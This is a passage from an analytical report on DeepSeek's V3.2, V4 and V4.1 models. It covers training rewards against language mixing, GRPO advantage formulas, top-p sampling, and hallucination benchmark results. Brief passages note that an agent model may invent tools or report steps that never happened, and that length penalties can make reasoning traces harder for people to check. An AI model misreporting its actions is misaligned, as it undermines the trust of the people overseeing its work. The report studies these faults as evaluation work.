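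In that last stage, DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct outcomes and consistent language on reasoning and agent tasks, and penalized length. For general requests, the only reward it lists is a grade from a language model, which scores each response against a rubric written for the prompt. V3.2 may therefore depend on the rubric to keep its answers to general requests in one language, whereas R1's language reward covered those requests too.

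Terminus was probably trained with the same language reward. DeepSeek-AI states that Terminus and V3.2-Exp, the trial version released a week later, used the same post-training strategy, and that V3.2 kept that strategy. If so, Terminus, which DeepSeek credited with "fewer" mix-ups, still mixed languages occasionally despite the reward. It isn't clear whether DeepSeek used the reward for the original V3.1.

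V3.2's version of GRPO also changes the effect of such a reward. For R1, DeepSeek-AI divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which made a slightly mixed trace as costly as a heavily mixed one when everything else was equal. For V3.2, it only subtracts the mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Suppose again that the model answers a Chinese question correctly four times, with three traces entirely in Chinese and one that contains some English. If the language reward has the same formula and weight as R1's, and the traces are equally long, the mixed trace's advantage is:

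| Share of the mixed trace in Chinese | R1's calculation | V3.2's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.73 | −0.60 |
| 80% | −1.73 | −0.15 |
| 99% | −1.73 | −0.0075 |
| 99.9% | −1.73 | −0.00075 |

The new calculation is fairer to a trace that mentions one foreign name, but it hardly discourages a single stray character in a thousand words, the fault that broke file paths in V3.1. The model would still lose its reward for a correct outcome if a stray character in a path made the task fail.

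DeepSeek-AI found a second way to prevent language mixing by restricting the words the model could try during training. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely next tokens, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. Suppose that after "10 times 6", the model gives "is" a probability of 90%, "equals" 7%, the Chinese word "等于" 2%, and everything else 1%. With a total of 95%, top-p sampling keeps only "is" and "equals" and rescales them to 92.8% and 7.2%, so the model can't switch to Chinese at that point.

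GRPO would reinforce an unlikely Chinese word or a stray 极 if it happened to appear in a correct answer. Top-p sampling prevents most of these accidents by excluding low-probability tokens.

But the restriction creates a mismatch. The model generated "is" with a probability of 92.8%, while the training calculation would use the unrestricted 90%, as though the model had become 3% less likely to write the word. DeepSeek-AI corrects this by recording which tokens the program removed and removing them from the training calculation too, which it calls Keep Sampling Mask. It reports that combining the restriction with this technique "effectively preserves language consistency during RL training", but gives no figures.

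Top-p sampling can't prevent every switch of language. If the model gives "等于" a 30% chance because it often reasons about such problems in Chinese, the word stays among the options, so the language reward is still needed to discourage it.

DeepSeek-AI's continued use of the reward is indirect evidence that the tendency to mix languages had not gone away. In its earlier test for *DeepSeek-R1*, language consistency deteriorated during RL without the reward, and V3.2 went through thousands of steps of RL. But DeepSeek-AI might have kept the reward because it took little effort, without checking whether it was still needed. To find out, it would have to repeat the test on V3.2 with the reward removed. The use of the reward in training also doesn't establish how often the finished V3.2 mixes languages.

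### Language control in V4

DeepSeek built V4 on new and differently sized base models, with 284 billion parameters for Flash and 1.6 trillion for Pro. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it adapted V3.2's method for training specialists, including GRPO, but replaced the final combined RL stage with on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own responses, and more than ten specialists act as its teachers by supplying the probabilities they would have given to each next token. Training minimizes:

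$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

*π<sub>θ</sub>* is the final model, *π<sub>E<sub>i</sub></sub>* is specialist *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight. The divergence *D<sub>KL</sub>* is large when the final model gives a high probability to tokens that the specialist gives a low probability. If the final model gives "等于" a 2% chance in an English trace and the mathematics specialist gives it 0.01%, that token adds about 0.02 × ln(200) ≈ 0.11 to the divergence. If the specialist also gives it 2%, the token adds nothing.

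The final model therefore learns to mix languages about as much as its teachers do, so it would pick up the mixing from any specialist that mixes them. Learning from teachers could still work better than a language reward, because the model gets a correction at every word instead of one score for the whole trace. It also removes the last RL stage, where the final model might otherwise have drifted.

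DeepSeek doesn't list a language-consistency reward in its account of V4's post-training. It may still have used one to train the specialist models, since it based their training on V3.2's and describes their rewards only as specific to each field. None of the benchmarks it reports for the finished V4 models measures language consistency.

V4 also keeps its earlier reasoning for the whole conversation when it uses tools, whereas V3.2 discards it each time the user sends a new message. DeepSeek made this change so that the model wouldn't have to work out its plan again. But a switch into Chinese early in a long task could then stay in the model's context and encourage further switches, so it would be worth testing V4 on long tasks as well as single questions.

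DeepSeek changed only the post-training in the July 2026 update, V4-Flash-0731, so neither the architecture nor the number of parameters could explain any difference from the preview in language mixing or hallucination.

### Pressure on readability

None of the rewards DeepSeek-AI lists for V3.2's reasoning tasks depends on whether a person can follow the trace, and the length penalty could make traces harder to follow. Of two correct traces in English, the shorter one earns more. A model can shorten a trace by cutting pointless repetition, which helps the reader, but it can also cut the steps that connect one line to the next. For example, "20, 120, minus 18, ok" would earn more than a full explanation of 17 × 6.

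V4 has a non-thinking mode and two thinking modes, High and Max. DeepSeek used a weaker length penalty for Max and begins its prompt with an instruction to "Explicitly write out your entire deliberation process". Users of Max may therefore see more of the intermediate steps, but will have much more to read.

DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1-Flash-1017, is still wordy, though the company promoted it partly on speed (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* that the model produced 210 million tokens across ten tests, against a median of 140 million for comparable models. Length alone is a poor measure of readability, but few people would read that much reasoning closely enough to catch a mistake.

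### Hallucination in V3.1

Vectara found unsupported statements in 5.5% of V3.1's summaries, or about 46 of 831. That is lower than R1-0528's 7.7% and higher than the original V3's 3.9%. The first difference is about 1.8 standard errors and the second about 1.5, so V3.1 can't be clearly separated from either model on this test. (The table's date line reads 12 August 2025, nine days before V3.1 came out, so Vectara must have added the result without changing the date.)

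Vectara doesn't state whether it used V3.1's thinking mode. It lists the thinking version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately from the ordinary one, so "DeepSeek-V3.1" without a thinking label may mean the non-thinking mode. If so, the natural comparison is with the previous chat model, V3-0324, which had a rate of 8.0%. The improvement would then be about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

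V3.1's summaries were also much shorter than R1-0528's, averaging 78 words instead of 139. V3.1 had about 7.1 flagged summaries per 10,000 words, and R1-0528 had about 5.5. Someone who wants a short summary would do better with V3.1, but its lower error rate per summary may come partly from writing less.

Vectara has since moved to a newer set of documents. Hallucination rates from the two sets shouldn't be compared, even for the same model, because they depend on the length and difficulty of the documents being summarized. If a later DeepSeek model scored 8% on the new set, that would not show it was worse than V3.1 unless V3.1 had scored lower on the same set.

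### Hallucination in V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek tested V4's factual knowledge on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of the obscure questions on which R1-0528 had slipped. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Base model | Non-thinking | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 30.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| V4-Pro | 55.2 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

V3.2's base model scored 28.3, so most of V4-Pro's improvement came before post-training. DeepSeek attributes the gap between Pro and Flash to size, since a larger network can retain more of its training data. Retaining more facts reduces factual hallucination differently from the corrections discussed so far, because the model can answer more questions correctly even if its behavior on the rest doesn't change.

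Both models also answered more questions correctly when they reasoned for longer, which counts against the idea that reasoning generally damages recall. However, the scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals. In Max mode, V4-Pro gave wrong answers to at most 42.1% of the questions and V4-Flash to at most 65.9%, but the true figures could be far lower if the models often declined to answer.

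V3.1's SimpleQA score can also mislead. The model card reports 93.4%, roughly three times R1's score, but lists the result under tool use, so the model could look the answers up. The score rose to 96.8% for Terminus. A user on Hugging Face asked whether the V3.1 figure was a typo.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives no rate for source hallucination, but it includes some relevant comments. DeepSeek had people compare V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese. It praised V4-Pro for anticipating what users wanted and "frequently providing supplementary insights", but said the model was weaker at condensing long texts into short summaries. Supplementary insights may be welcome in a business proposal, but Vectara marked R1 down for this kind of addition in summaries that were supposed to keep to their source.

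DeepSeek also found V4-Pro better than V3.2 at answering questions from search results, particularly when the user wanted a single fact. These were comparisons of overall quality, so an answer could win even if it included a claim that the search results didn't support.

The reward for general requests could help or hurt. DeepSeek trains the same V4 network to write these responses and to grade them against rubrics. If a rubric requires the response to keep to a document, RL will favor responses that do. But if the model tends to add true details that aren't in the document when it writes, it may also fail to penalize them when it grades.

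Artificial Analysis has tested later models on AA-Omniscience, which separates wrong answers from refusals. Its overall index includes that test for V4.1-Flash-1017 and, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*, for V4-Flash-0731. The overall score doesn't show how often a model hallucinates, because it also covers programming, science and office work. If AA-Omniscience had a tenth of the weight, a model could lose 10 points on it and offset that by gaining just over one point on each of the other nine tests.

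The overall scores are also hard to compare over time, because Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests between scoring V4-Flash-0731 at 50 and V4.1-Flash-1017 at 45. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in September Artificial Analysis gave the first V4.1-Flash only 40 while calling it DeepSeek's new flagship.

The headline of *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Ferreira, 2026) states that V4.1-Flash "still battles hallucinations in agentic workloads", meaning long tasks that a model carries out with tools. Hallucination in these tasks can include inventing a tool or reporting a step that never happened, so its rate may not rise and fall with the rate for summaries or factual questions. The headline doesn't compare V4.1-Flash with an earlier DeepSeek model.

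### The faults by release

The percentages for source hallucination are from Vectara's older set of documents. A dash doesn't mean that a fault is absent or that nobody has tested for it.

| Release | Language mixing | Unreadable reasoning | Source hallucination | Factual hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reported by DeepSeek; measured | Reported by DeepSeek; measured on a doubtful host | – | Correct answers only |
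| R1 | Claimed reduced; measured, still present | Claimed improved; measured, results depend on the host | Measured: 14.3% | Measured, with mixed results |
| V3-0324 | – | No separate trace | Measured: 8.0% | – |
| R1-0528 | Stray characters reported in a compressed copy | – | Claimed cut by 45–50%; measured: 7.7% | Measured: at least as many wrong answers as right |
| V3.1 | Reported by users, with stray characters | – | Measured: 5.5% | – |
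| V3.1-Terminus | Claimed reduced; stray characters claimed fixed | – | – | – |
| V3.2-Exp and V3.2 | Reward still in use; no rate published by DeepSeek | – | – | – |
| V4 preview | No rate published by DeepSeek | – | No rate published by DeepSeek | Correct answers only |
| V4-Flash-0731 | – | – | – | Measured, within an overall index |
| V4-Pro-0813 | – | – | – | – |
| V4.1-Flash | – | – | Hallucination reported in agent tasks, kind unspecified | Hallucination reported in agent tasks, kind unspecified |
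| V4.1-Flash-1017 | – | – | – | Measured, within an overall index |
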